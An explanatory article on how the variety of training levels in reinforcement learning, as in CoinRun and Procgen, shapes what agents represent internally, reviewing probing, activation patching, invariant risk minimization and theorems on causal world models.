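# How the Breadth of Training Environments Changes What an Agent Represents Internally

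## What is varied in training, and how can one see what changes inside the agent?

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs by trial and error. A program, called the agent, acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward when things go well, and a training procedure makes the actions that led to reward more likely. The agent can control a robot arm, play a video game or, if it is a language model, operate other software. Today the agent is nearly always a neural network, which takes in a description of the situation as numbers, passes them through layers of simple units and outputs a choice of action. Training changes the weights, which are the strengths of the connections between those units.

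Such a network can train in one environment or in many. Training in many often helps it perform in unfamiliar ones, but a better score doesn't show what changed inside the network. Its inner layers may have learned to represent what matters for the task and discard the rest, or its behavior may still depend on a clue that happened to work in every training environment. To tell which happened, researchers need to know exactly what varied in training and have tools for examining the inner layers.

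### An agent and its coin

A simple example is CoinRun, a video game that Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). The agent controls a character that starts at the far left of a level. A single coin lies at the far right, with obstacles in between, some of them moving, that kill the character on contact. The only reward is a fixed amount for touching the coin. Play ends when the character touches the coin or dies, or after 1,000 time steps.

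At each step the network receives an observation, here an image of the screen, and its policy turns that image into a probability for each available action, written π(a|s) for action a in situation s. The return is the total reward of an episode, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a number just below 1, so that later rewards count for less. Cobbe and colleagues set γ at 0.999 because good play takes between 50 and 500 steps, depending on the level. If the coin gives a reward of 1, a coin the agent is sure to reach adds about 0.95 to the return when it is 50 steps away and about 0.61 when it is 500 steps away.

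The value function, V(s), estimates the return still to come. It should be high on a clear run to the coin and low in front of an obstacle with no room left to jump. Many training methods learn a policy (the actor) and a value function (the critic) together. The advantage is the difference between the return the agent got and the return the critic predicted. If the critic predicted 0.6 and the agent got 0.9, the advantage is 0.3. Training makes the recent actions more likely when the advantage is positive and less likely when it is negative.

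The actor and critic are often one network with two sets of outputs, as in the agents that control simulated robot arms in *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2019). After training, only the actor's output moves the character, so someone who inspects the shared layers may find information that improves the critic's estimate but has no effect on how the character moves.

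### Two million levels, one end for the coin

A level is one concrete instance of an environment: in CoinRun, one arrangement of platforms, obstacles and coin. The training distribution is the range of levels on which an agent practices, with the frequency of each kind. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write this down with a context c, such as a random seed or a list of settings, which determines the level and stays constant until the episode ends. If p(c) is the probability of each context and M_c the level that results, the expected return of a policy is

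R(π) = E_{c∼p(c)} [ R(π, M_c) ],

that is, its average over levels, weighted by how often each occurs. A kind of level that hardly ever comes up hardly affects the number that training tries to raise.

In CoinRun, the context is one of 2³² seeds, and each seed always produces the same level. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues trained one agent without limiting the seeds. It met about two million different levels, and the coin was at the far right in all of them. The number of levels is therefore a poor guide to the breadth of training, which also depends on the axes of variation along which the levels differ. Another million seeds would have added new platform placements, but the coin would still have been at the far right.

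Kirk and colleagues sort the axes into four kinds, and counted how many of 55 research environments vary each.

| What varies | In the coin game | Environments, of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state, including layout | Platforms, obstacles or the coin sit elsewhere | 42 |
| Observation (appearance) | Backgrounds, colors or lighting change | 29 |
| Reward | A gem pays instead of the coin | 20 |
| Dynamics (physics) | The character slides further or jumps higher | 19 |

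Goal position belongs in the top row because moving the coin changes the starting state but not the rule that the coin gives reward. Changing which object gives reward is a separate axis, and the agent then usually needs some indication of the current goal, because otherwise no single policy could do well everywhere. Only one of the 55 environments varied physics alone, and none varied reward alone. These counts partly reflect convenience, since moving or repainting objects is easier than building a simulator with adjustable physics.

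Seeds also limit experiments because one seed sets the layout, obstacles and colors all at once. An experimenter who has only seeds can choose how many levels the agent gets and little else. Separate controls allow more precise tests. For example, if training covers a range of friction and a range of brightness, a test level can stay inside both ranges (interpolation) or go beyond one or both (extrapolation). If the slippery levels in training were always dark, a bright slippery level tests a new combination of familiar values. Kirk and colleagues recommend environments that combine seeds with controls. That advice looks clearly right for studying representations, because without a control for the coin's position, nobody can find out whether the position matters.

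### Robots that leave the simulator, players that memorize

Most of the variety in this field comes from two engineering traditions. Domain randomization, training on levels whose properties are drawn at random from a fixed distribution, grew out of robotics. Trial and error on a real robot is slow and can be dangerous, so engineers prefer to train in simulation. But every simulator is somewhat wrong about friction, wear, light and texture, a mismatch roboticists call the reality gap.

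Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, kept their simulator's rendering crude and varied it instead of making it more realistic. For every training image they drew new textures for the table, the floor, the robot and the objects, new lights, a slightly different camera position, and up to ten distracting objects. They hoped that with enough variability the real world would be just another variation. A network trained only on such images located simple shapes in real webcam pictures with an average error of about 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulated ones, so the gap between simulation and reality had narrowed but not closed. The network learned from labeled images rather than from reward, though a robot could then use it to grasp objects.

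Researchers had randomized physics before Tobin and colleagues, who cite a controller that learned to pivot a tool in a simulator with random friction and delays, and then worked on a real robot. They also cite a drone policy by Sadeghi and Levine that trained in varied simulated scenes and flew in real hallways. Researchers now usually call it visual randomization when appearance varies and dynamics randomization when physics does.

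Procedural generation, the production of levels by algorithm from a seed, entered reinforcement learning as a way to prevent memorizing. For years the standard test was a set of Atari games in which agents trained and were tested on the same, nearly unchanging game. An agent could score well by approximately memorizing a sequence of moves. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) showed how misleading such scores can be. They built Procgen, a suite of 16 games whose generator varies layouts, images, and where and when things appear. They then removed this variety by giving agents the same levels in the same order every time. In most of the games, the agents became competent at the first several levels, but testing them with the levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the levels in general.

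Visual randomization is meant to teach the network to ignore things that should not matter, mostly by scrambling them, whereas procedural generation mostly rearranges things that do matter so that the network has to find them again each time.

### Absent, encoded, used

A representation is the pattern of activity in a network's inner layers for a given input, in practice a long list of numbers. It is invariant to an irrelevant property if it stays nearly the same when that property changes. *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) describes an image o(x, e) as depending on relevant properties x, such as an object's position, and irrelevant properties e, such as its texture. If the right answer does not depend on e, training on many random values of e favors predictions that do not vary with e. But the training objective acts on the output,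 so the inner layers can still encode the texture as long as the output is correct.

Dai and colleagues measured invariance directly by recording the internal activity of their robot agents under several test conditions and comparing how much the patterns overlapped. Heavy overlap means that the network is largely invariant to whatever distinguishes the conditions. Overlap alone is not enough, because a layer that responded to nothing would also show it, so the same layer must also respond when the target moves.

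A spurious cue is a feature that predicts reward in training without causing it. In CoinRun, the right-hand end of the level is a spurious cue because reaching it coincides with reward in every training level, although only the coin gives reward. An agent shows goal misgeneralization if it competently runs to the end even when the coin is elsewhere, passing the coin on the way.

Claims about what goes on inside such an agent vary in strength. For example, the fact that the coin is to the character's left is absent from the representation if nothing in the network's activity depends on it, encoded if one can recover it from the activity, and used if altering its encoding changes what the character does. Use can also be conditional. A network might send the character right by default and use the coin's position only when the coin is within jumping distance.

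A classifier can recover information from a network's activity even when the network does not need that information for its task. The clearest demonstrations involve language networks, but the same reasoning applies to agents. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using data in which every main verb was in the past tense. Tense could not help with that task. A small classifier still recovered the tense of new sentences from the networks' activity about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and accuracy was barely higher for networks trained on mixed tenses. Much of the tense information was already in the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. Similarly, an agent's inner layers may contain the coin's position simply because the image does.

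In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) erased information from a layer of BERT, a language model that predicts words from context, and measured the effect on its predictions. A classifier could identify the beginnings of phrases from the layer's activity with 85% accuracy. After they erased everything a linear classifier could find about those beginnings, word-prediction accuracy went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Erasing parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) cut it from 94.1% to 61.9%, whereas erasing the same number of random directions left it at 89.7%. The layer encoded both kinds of information, but this evidence suggests that the rest of the network used only the parts of speech.

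In the same experiments, the model used some information only under certain conditions. Erasing the ends of phrases did no harm when the word to be predicted was visible in the input, but it lowered performance by 1.5 percentage points when the word was hidden, compared with 0.4 for erasing random directions. The effect is small, but a test with only visible words would have missed it.

### Looking at behavior, and looking inside

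The easiest way to test what an agent has learned is to change a level. If the coin in CoinRun is moved to the left and the character still runs right, that is evidence against the claim that the agent seeks coins, however well it scored before. Success is harder to interpret. On ordinary CoinRun levels, where the coin is at the right-hand end, an agent that seeks the coin and an agent that safely runs to that end earn the same perfect score. A perfect score on a hundred background colors doesn't prove invariance to color either. The network might contain one coin detector for light backgrounds and another for dark ones, with very different activity but the same policy, and it could then fail on a new color. The popular measure of generalization, training score minus test score, can also mislead because, as Kirk and colleagues note, it is likely to be zero for an agent that acts at random.

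Saliency maps are colored overlays that mark the parts of an image to which the network's output is most sensitive. To make one, a researcher blurs or masks each patch in turn and records how much the output changes, or computes the sensitivity from the network's gradients. A bright spot on the coin is not enough to show that the agent is pursuing the coin. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found 46 claims based on such maps in 11 papers on game-playing agents, and only three of those claims were accompanied by a more direct experiment.

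Atrey and colleagues then ran their own experiments by changing the game itself. In Amidar, a game resembling Pac-Man, the saliency maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's figure. The researchers froze the score, counted it down or replaced it with random numbers. These changes hurt the agent's performance to different degrees, but the maps stayed much the same. In Breakout, where a ball knocks out bricks, the maps highlighted the area around a gap in the wall, as if the agent had learned to aim for gaps. When the researchers shifted the bricks and the gap sideways, the highlighted area did not simply move with them. Such maps are useful for suggesting what to test next.

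A probe is a small model trained to extract a chosen fact from the network's activity. It is usually linear, computing Wh + b from the activity h and taking the answer from the result. Researchers keep probes simple because a powerful probe may compute the fact itself instead of finding it in the activity. For the same reason, they compare probes with baselines, for example by retraining the probe on randomly assigned labels to see how much worse it does. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used linear probes to look for planned moves in an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and included a comparison to check that the probes were not computing the plans themselves.

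A probe may predict the coin's position in CoinRun almost perfectly without showing that the agent uses that position to choose its actions. If the probe was trained on ordinary levels, where the coin is always at the end, it may have learned to locate the end of the level instead. Training and testing it on levels with displaced coins removes that problem. But the probe would be just as accurate if no later layer used the coin's position, or if the critic used it and the actor did not. Claims that information is absent are the hardest to support, because the information may be there in a form that the probe cannot extract. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists inferring "not encoded" from a weak probe result among the misuses of the method.

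To test whether an agent uses the information it encodes, researchers have to change its activity or weights and see whether its behavior changes. The bluntest method is to switch off a unit or a group of units and measure how much performance drops. Dai and colleagues did something similar with their agents' memory, holding it at a constant value to see whether the agents relied on it. They recommend using the average value rather than zero, because the later layers may never receive zero in normal operation, and the agent could perform worse for that reason alone.

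More selective methods leave the units in place and erase one direction in the activity. If w is the direction along which a probe finds the coin's position, the edited activity is

h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w.

A drop in performance after this edit does not prove that the agent uses the coin's position, since any damage to the network can hurt performance. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) sets out four conditions for the argument, which apply easily to the coin: the position must be present in the activity, play must get worse without it, the drop must be larger than the one caused by erasing an equal amount of random information, and explicitly giving the position back must restore play to nearly its old level. Unchanged performance is even weaker evidence, because networks often hold the same information in several places. Barez and colleagues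 caution that it may only mean the network used a second copy.

Replacement, or activation patching, is the most informative of these tools. The experimenter records the agent's activity on a level with the coin to the left, then runs the agent on an otherwise identical level with the coin to the right and overwrites part of its activity with the recording. If the character now heads left, the overwritten part carries the coin's position in a form that the policy uses. The experimenter has to choose which layer and which part to overwrite, and a wrong choice can hide a real effect. The choice of levels matters just as much. If an agent uses the coin's position only at close range, the swap would have no effect while the coin was far away, but would turn the character around a few steps before it reached the coin.

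## Why would a wider range of environments change what a network learns?

Training on two million CoinRun levels did not eliminate one shortcut, so breadth alone guarantees little. There are good theoretical reasons to expect wider training to change what a network learns, but they all depend on conditions that ordinary training may not meet.

### Memorizing becomes more expensive

An agent could play every CoinRun level by memorizing the right moves. The game has seven distinct actions and a typical run lasts about 50 steps, so a plain recording of the moves takes about 140 bits per level, or 9 kilobytes for 500 levels and 35 megabytes for two million. A rule such as "jump when an obstacle is near, otherwise head for the coin" takes the same space for any number of levels. If the network's memory is limited, or if training finds compact solutions more easily, the network will learn the rule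 instead of memorizing moves once there are enough levels.

An agent may memorize its training levels even when a general rule would also earn reward. *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues, 2020) traces this problem to the reuse of levels. A reused level responds the same way every time the agent repeats the same actions. A careful player on a new level has to allow for hazards still off the screen, but an agent that recognizes the level can take a running jump because it has learned that nothing dangerous lies at the landing spot. The best policy that identifies the level provably earns at least as much on the training levels as the best policy that only estimates the current state of the game, but the ranking reverses on new levels.

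They illustrate this with a slot machine. If it has 50 arms, one of which pays 60% of the time and the others 10%, the general policy always pulls the good arm and earns 0.6 per pull. If a fixed seed makes the outcomes repeat in every run, an agent that has memorized them earns almost 1 per pull, because at least one arm pays on 99.8% of pulls. If that agent picked at random among the paying arms, its memorized choices would earn only about 0.16 per pull once the outcomes were redrawn.

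The same thing happens, less dramatically, in CoinRun. Bertran and colleagues gave 10 points for reaching the coin and trained a baseline agent on 500 levels. It averaged 9.74 on those levels and 7.47 on new ones. An agent trained on unlimited levels averaged 9.05 on new levels and 9.14 on the baseline's 500, slightly worse than the baseline did there. It also took 4.65 more steps than the baseline on those 500 levels, on average in successful runs, though this difference varied a lot from level to level.

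Bertran and colleagues also bound the average gap between a policy's value on its training levels and its value in general:

gap ≤ √(2C² · I / n)

Here n is the number of training levels, C is the range of possible returns, and I is the mutual information between the policy and its training levels, roughly how much one could learn about those levels by inspecting the policy. If I stays fixed while n grows a hundredfold, the bound shrinks tenfold. But if the policy retains a constant amount k about every level, then I = kn, the n cancels, and the bound stays at C√(2k) however many levels are added. More levels therefore help only if the network stores less about each one. A large network can keep storing the same amount per level until n is very large, and recognizing a level takes little information. Twenty-one bits are enough to tell two million levels apart, and a single screen image holds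 far more.

The memorization argument also doesn't distinguish between equally compact rules that work on all training levels. It gives no reason to expect a network to learn "go to the coin" rather than "run right and jump over obstacles," which is just as compact.

### Variety eliminates accidental cues

If the CoinRun screen had a million yes/no cues unrelated to the goal, such as whether one patch is brighter than its neighbor, each cue would have a 1/2 chance of matching the goal in any given level. On average, 1,000,000 × (1/2)ⁿ of them would match in all n levels, which is about 977 cues for 10 levels and about 0.001 for 30. A cue that the level generator ties to the goal would match in every level, no matter how many there are.

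Most troublesome cues probably fall in between. The table gives the expected number that still fit, starting from a million cues of each kind.

| How often the cue matches the goal | After 10 levels | After 30 levels | After 1,000 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 977 | 0.001 | practically 0 |
| 99% | 904,000 | 740,000 | 43 |
| 99.9% | 990,000 | 970,000 | 368,000 |
| 100% | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

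The table overstates the effect of variety because it discards a cue at the first mismatch. Reinforcement learning maximizes average return, so it can preserve a cue that occasionally fails. A theorem on rare distinguishing levels, which belongs with goal misgeneralization, makes this precise. The calculation also assumes that the levels are independent draws. Thirty levels with the same color theme count as only one test of any cue that depends on that theme.

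A bigger weakness is that the list of candidate rules is enormous, because a network can combine cues. Twenty yes/no features can occur in about a million patterns, so 2^1,048,576 rules assign a yes or no to every pattern. Each new pattern in training halves the number of rules that still fit, which leaves 2^1,048,546 after 30 patterns. Nearly all of them are arbitrary lookup tables. Training will settle on a sensible rule only if it already favors simple ones, and a rule that is simple for a network may not be the one its designers intended. For example, a wall at the end of a level may be easier to detect than a small coin.

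Variety in training doesn't help with a cue that is systematically linked to the goal unless the variety breaks that link. Ding, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Seeing is not Believing*, give the example of a self-driving car that always meets heavy traffic by day and light traffic at night. Brightness and traffic are linked only because both follow from a hidden factor, the daily rhythm of sunlight and human activity. A car that has learned to rely on the link may fail on a busy night. Adding noise to every camera image wouldn't help, because traffic would still be heavy in bright scenes and light in dark ones.

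Ding and colleagues prove a related result about agents that prepare for the worst case within some distance of their training conditions. In some problems, an agent that prepares for unstructured disturbances of any size does much worse than one that prepares for changes in the hidden factor. When the hidden factor shifts far enough, the loss over T steps is at least T/8. Each step gives a reward of at most 1, so this is at least an eighth of the highest conceivable return. The theorem is about worst-case planning, so it applies to randomly drawn levels only by analogy, but the analogy seems close.

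### How many environments does it take to separate a cause from a cue?

Even a cue that never fails outright can be distinguished from the true cause if its reliability changes from one group of examples to another while the true cause's reliability stays the same. Researchers have mostly developed this idea for prediction from labeled examples. They call each group an "environment," meaning a source of data with its own statistics. In a game, an environment in this sense would be a whole family of levels.

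Suppose the end of the level shows the direction of the coin correctly in 90% of the levels in one family and 80% in another, while a blurry view of the coin itself is right 75% of the time in both. Ordinary training pools the two families and leans on the end of the level, which is right 85% of the time overall. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, proposed a stricter objective. It looks for a representation Φ and a classifier w that

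minimize the average over e of R_e(w∘Φ), subject to w minimizing R_e(w∘Φ) in every environment e,

where R_e is the prediction error in environment e. A classifier that uses the end of the level ought to trust it at odds of 9 to 1 in the first family and 4 to 1 in the second. No single w is best in both, so the constraint rules the cue out, and the blurry view of the coin passes. But if the end of the level were right 90% of the time in both families, it would pass as well.

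Arjovsky and colleagues' guarantee for linear representations requires a number of environments that grows in proportion to the representation's parameters. They call this requirement pessimistic, and two environments were often enough in their experiments. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, found a sharp threshold in a simple linear model with unlimited data from each environment. Invariant risk minimization recovers the ideal predictor if there are more environments than features whose statistics shift, so 100 such features require 101 environments. With fewer environments, its solution relies on shifting features, and some predictor that uses only those features has a lower training error than the ideal one.

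The results are worse for nonlinear representations, which are the kind deep networks learn. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that a predictor can nearly optimize the training objective and almost match the ideal predictor on the training distribution, yet behave like an ordinarily trained one when the test environment is different enough. If the correlations reverse in the test environment, its accuracy falls to almost zero. Avoiding this requires training environments that roughly cover the possible test environments. Practical versions of the method also have weaknesses. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) describes simple cases in which two environments contain all the necessary information, but a common variant still picks the wrong predictor.

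The number of environments is a crude measure of breadth. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) use a separation parameter, γ, to measure how much the spurious features vary between environments. At γ = 0, it can be impossible to identify the right features even with unlimited data. Above zero, and under further assumptions, the number of examples needed per environment is proportional to 1/γ², so halving γ quadruples the data required. A few very different environments can therefore be more useful than many similar ones. Every spurious feature also has to vary, since a large change in one can leave another unchanged. Even that may not be enough, because Zhou and colleagues construct cases in which an exhaustive search would find the right features but no efficient algorithm could, unless a standard kind of hardness assumption is false.

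In a small example from *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025), two environments with two features each left two different sets of features that both looked invariant, and a third environment eliminated one of the sets. But more environments do not always leave a single answer. According to *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026), the set of an outcome's direct causes stays invariant when other features are added to it, as long as none of them is an effect of the outcome. The direct causes are only the smallest invariant set, and even that requires extra conditions on the environments. A network could therefore represent many features besides the direct causes and still pass every test of invariance.

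These results probably overstate how well reinforcement learning would find invariant features. An ordinary agent trains on pooled levels, with no labels for the families they come from and no constraint that one rule be best in every family. If a method designed to find invariant features requires this much from its data, plain reward maximization is unlikely to find them with less.

### What must an agent know if it copes with every change?

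Another argument comes from *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), which proves that an agent must have learned a causal model of its environment if it performs well under a very wide range of changes. Such a model consists of a graph, with an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences, and a probability for each value of a variable given its direct causes. The changes are local interventions and random mixtures of them. A local intervention alters one variable without regard to the others, for example by fixing its value or moving an object a set distance. If an agent acts optimally under all these changes, its policy determines the graph and the probabilities for every variable that directly or indirectly affects its reward.

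It may seem odd that choices alone could reveal so much. Take a simplified case in which an agent must go left or right without seeing the coin. A signpost influences where the coin lands: the coin lies where the sign points with some probability θ above one half. An experimenter forces the coin to the right with probability q, and otherwise turns the sign to the left. Going left then succeeds with probability (1 − q)θ, and going right with probability q + (1 − q)(1 − θ). As q rises, the best choice switches from left to right at

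q* = 1 − 1/(2θ).

For θ = 0.9 the switch comes at about 0.44, and for θ = 0.6 at about 0.17. An agent that always makes the best choice must switch at exactly that point, so an observer can work out θ from its behavior. If the sign and the coin were merely correlated, turning the sign the other way would not move the switching point. The proof uses many such switching points to reconstruct the whole graph.

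Real agents fall short of the optimum, so a second theorem allows some regret. If the agent's expected reward stays within δ of the best possible under every such change, then for small δ the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to δ. The reconstruction may omit weak causal links.

The theorem makes the very strong assumption that the agent can cope with local interventions on every variable in the environment, including those it cannot observe. A CoinRun agent that runs past a displaced coin fails this requirement, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Training on many environments doesn't guarantee the successful adaptation that the theorem assumes. Richens and Everitt acknowledge that although wide training rewards having a causal model, an agent can't learn one that its training data don't identify.

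The result also requires that the agent's decision not affect the environment, which is true of classification but of almost no games. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions do affect their surroundings.

The sequel varies the goals and keeps the environment fixed. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can pursue sequences of up to n sub-goals, and whose chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. From its policy one can recover P, the probability that a given action in a given situation leads to a given next situation, with an error of at most

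√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For an even-odds outcome and δ = 0.1, the bound is 0.24 at a depth of 11 sub-goals and 0.07 at a depth of 101. The method again relies on forced choices. Before trying a jump n times, for instance, the agent commits either to "at most k successes" or to "more than k," and the value of k at which it switches indicates how likely the jump is to succeed. The bound is useless at n = 1 because, as Richens and colleagues prove, the policy of an agent concerned only with the immediate next step can reveal nothing about these probabilities.

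They also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the recovered models were still accurate on average and improved as the agents mastered longer sequences.

Together, the two theorems imply that an agent needs strictly more causal knowledge to adapt to changed environments than to pursue new goals in a fixed one. If two variables change together, for example, an agent can plan for any goal once it knows how they evolve jointly. It needs to know which one influences the other only if something may interfere with one of them.

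### A model in the behavior, and a model in the network

Neither theorem describes how the model is stored. Richens and colleagues point out that theirs establishes a model in the agent's policy but leaves open whether the agent plans with it. The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* goes further and calls the term "world model" misleading. It compares the result to a classic theorem of decision theory, which shows that if a person bets consistently, we can reconstruct a scale of values that the person seems to maximize. That theorem doesn't show that the person's brain contains such a scale.

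This objection seems right, and it matters for anyone who hopes to find the model with a probe. An observer assembles the model from the agent's answers to many separate questions, so the network as a whole must hold the information, but no single pattern of activity has to contain it. A huge table of learned responses would satisfy the theorems just as well as an internal simulator would.

The post also objects that the agent in the 2024 theorem is told which change has occurred, as if it could observe the world from outside. Richens and Everitt have a good answer, which is that being told makes the task easier, so anything an agent must know when it is told, it must also know when it has to find out for itself.

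Later work relaxes other assumptions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the 2025 theorem to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their surroundings. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaces the guarantee for every goal with low average regret and comes closest to a statement about representations. Suppose an agent acts only on a memory M of what it has seen, and M is identical after two histories that call for opposite predictions. The agent must then do badly after at least one of them. If such confusions make up a share s of the tests, the average regret, as a fraction of the best possible success rate, is at least

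s · 2m / (1 + 2m),

where m is how far the true probabilities lie from one half. Say an outcome is 90% likely after one history and 10% likely after the other, so that m = 0.4. Confusing the two in 10% of the tests costs at least 4.4% of the attainable success. Confusing them in 0.1% of the tests may cost as little as 0.04%, which a training procedure might never notice. If no test separates the coin from the end of the level, s is zero and the theorem exerts no pressure at all. Nayebi accepts this limit openly: no theorem of this kind can force an agent to make distinctions that its goals never test.

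### Fewer adequate representations, or just more pieces?

If every task rules out some representations, a network that has to do many tasks should have fewer suitable representations available. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, call this the multitask scaling hypothesis and offer it as one reason why different networks might converge on similar representations. A representation that is adequate for ten tasks must be adequate for each of them, so an eleventh task can only shrink the set of adequate representations or leave it unchanged. The set stays the same if the added task tests nothing new, as with another million ordinary CoinRun levels. Their evidence comes mainly from vision and language models, so it applies only indirectly to game-playing agents.

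Nayebi proves a version of convergence in which two agents with vanishing regret on the same tests must divide their histories into the same groups, up to relabeling, provided that neither agent's memory makes distinctions the tests don't require. The result depends heavily on that condition, but real networks routinely encode information they don't need, as the sentence-judging networks did with verb tense.

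*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) challenges the idea that good performance implies good representations. Kumar and colleagues compared pairs of small networks that draw the same picture by turning each pixel's coordinates into a color. One network in each pair came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The other learned to reproduce the finished picture by gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks. The two networks produced nearly identical pictures but represented them differently. Changing a single weight in the Picbreeder network for a skull could open the mouth or close an eye, while similar changes in the trained network mostly distorted the image. Kumar and colleagues call representations like the trained network's fractured, because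 they split what should be one concept into separate pieces, and entangled, because they mix up things that should be independent.

An agent with separate coin detectors for light and dark backgrounds would be fractured in this sense. Training on more levels would make such duplication harder, for the same reason that it makes memorizing harder. Some interpretability researchers go further and propose a diversity hypothesis, which holds that recognizable features emerge only when training is varied enough. The picture-drawing networks don't show whether variety has these effects, because each learned a single image, which is about the narrowest training possible. They do show that two networks can behave almost identically and be organized very differently, so thousands of varied levels might merge an agent's separate coin detectors into one, or might simply add more of them.

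## Do agents trained on more levels recognize objects instead of memorizing levels?

The most direct evidence of how the variety of training levels affects a network comes from experiments that train identical networks on different numbers of levels. Most of these experiments measured only scores, which can show when an agent stops depending on levels it has seen before. A few studies also examined the network's internal representations to find out what it depends on instead.

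### How many levels does it take?

Cobbe and colleagues trained CoinRun agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and on an unlimited supply. Every agent trained for 256 million time steps, so those with more levels got less practice on each. They repeated everything five times with new sets of levels. They also compared a small network with three convolutional layers, which scan the image for local patterns, to a deeper network. The table gives the percentage of levels completed.

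| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

After training on 100 levels, both networks solved nearly all of those levels but failed a third of the new ones. The deeper network gained much more from variety. It had no advantage on new levels after training on 100, but it was more than 17 points ahead after training on 4,000. Its extra capacity seems to have mostly improved its general skill rather than helped it memorize more levels. The small network's training score fell to about 89%, probably because it could no longer memorize every level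 and had not learned a good enough rule to make up for it.

Other changes to training also help. With the number of levels fixed at 500, Cobbe and colleagues raised scores on new levels by penalizing large weights, masking random patches of the image, and making the agent's actions more random. Making the actions more random helped most.

The number of levels needed also depends on the game. In a maze game where the agent sees only the cells around it, agents trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99% of those and 87% of new ones, and the gap between old and new mazes disappeared only at around 128,000. In a harder version of CoinRun, with several coins scattered across platforms, training on more levels still improved scores after the gap had closed. Agents trained on 25,600 levels averaged 12.2 points on both old and new levels, while agents with unlimited levels averaged about 16 on both.

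Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels in Procgen, a suite of 16 games. Agents overfit small sets in almost every game and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores. In many games, the training score also rose once the set was large enough. Cobbe and colleagues attribute this rise to the easy levels in a large set, which act as a curriculum for the hard ones. The rise is good evidence that the agents learned something that carried over between levels, because an agent that only memorized would do worse with more levels.

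Similar curves appear when several agents share a level. McKee, Leibo and colleagues trained agents on 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 levels of four grid games (*Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, 2022). Depending on the game, the agents gathered apples, steered through traffic, cooked soup together or captured a flag. In all four games, the performance gap between training levels and 100 new ones was close to zero when agents trained on about 1,000 levels.

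Beyond a point, training on more levels weakened play on familiar levels in some of these games. McKee and colleagues had the flag-capturing teams play one another and rated them on the Elo scale used in chess. On new levels, the rating rose with every increase in the number of training levels, from 258 for teams trained on one level to 1,369 for teams trained on 10,000. On a level that all the teams had trained on, it peaked at 1,245 for teams trained on 100 levels and fell to 1,124 for those trained on 10,000. This fits the CoinRun finding that a player who recognizes a level can exploit it. McKee and colleagues caution that the number of unique levels is only a proxy for diversity.

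Interpreting a gap between two scores also requires a baseline. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) compares trained agents with an agent that presses buttons at random on the same levels. In the easy version of CoinRun, where reaching the coin earns 10 points, the random agent averaged 3.28 on new levels, so it reached the coin about a third of the time. Agents trained on 200 levels for a fairly short 8 million steps averaged 5.72. The original CoinRun mixes difficulties differently, so its random score may not be the same, but a two-thirds success rate on new levels is probably partly due to luck.

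In Heist, a Procgen game about collecting keys and opening locks, Keshari's agents improved measurably only on the 200 levels they trained on. After 25 million training steps, they scored 6.94 on those levels, compared with 3.54 for random play, but they did no better than random play on new levels.

Scores also depend on how the agent chooses actions from its probabilities. When Keshari's CoinRun agents always took the most probable action instead of sampling according to the probabilities, their average score on new levels dropped from 5.72 to 3.57, barely distinguishable from random play. In Miner, a digging game, the same change lowered the agents' score from five times that of random play to below it. Of eleven published codebases that test Procgen agents on new levels, nine sample actions without explicitly specifying this in the test code. Comparisons within one experiment remain valid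 because both scores use the same rule, but scores from different papers may not be comparable.

### Tracing a score to objects on the screen

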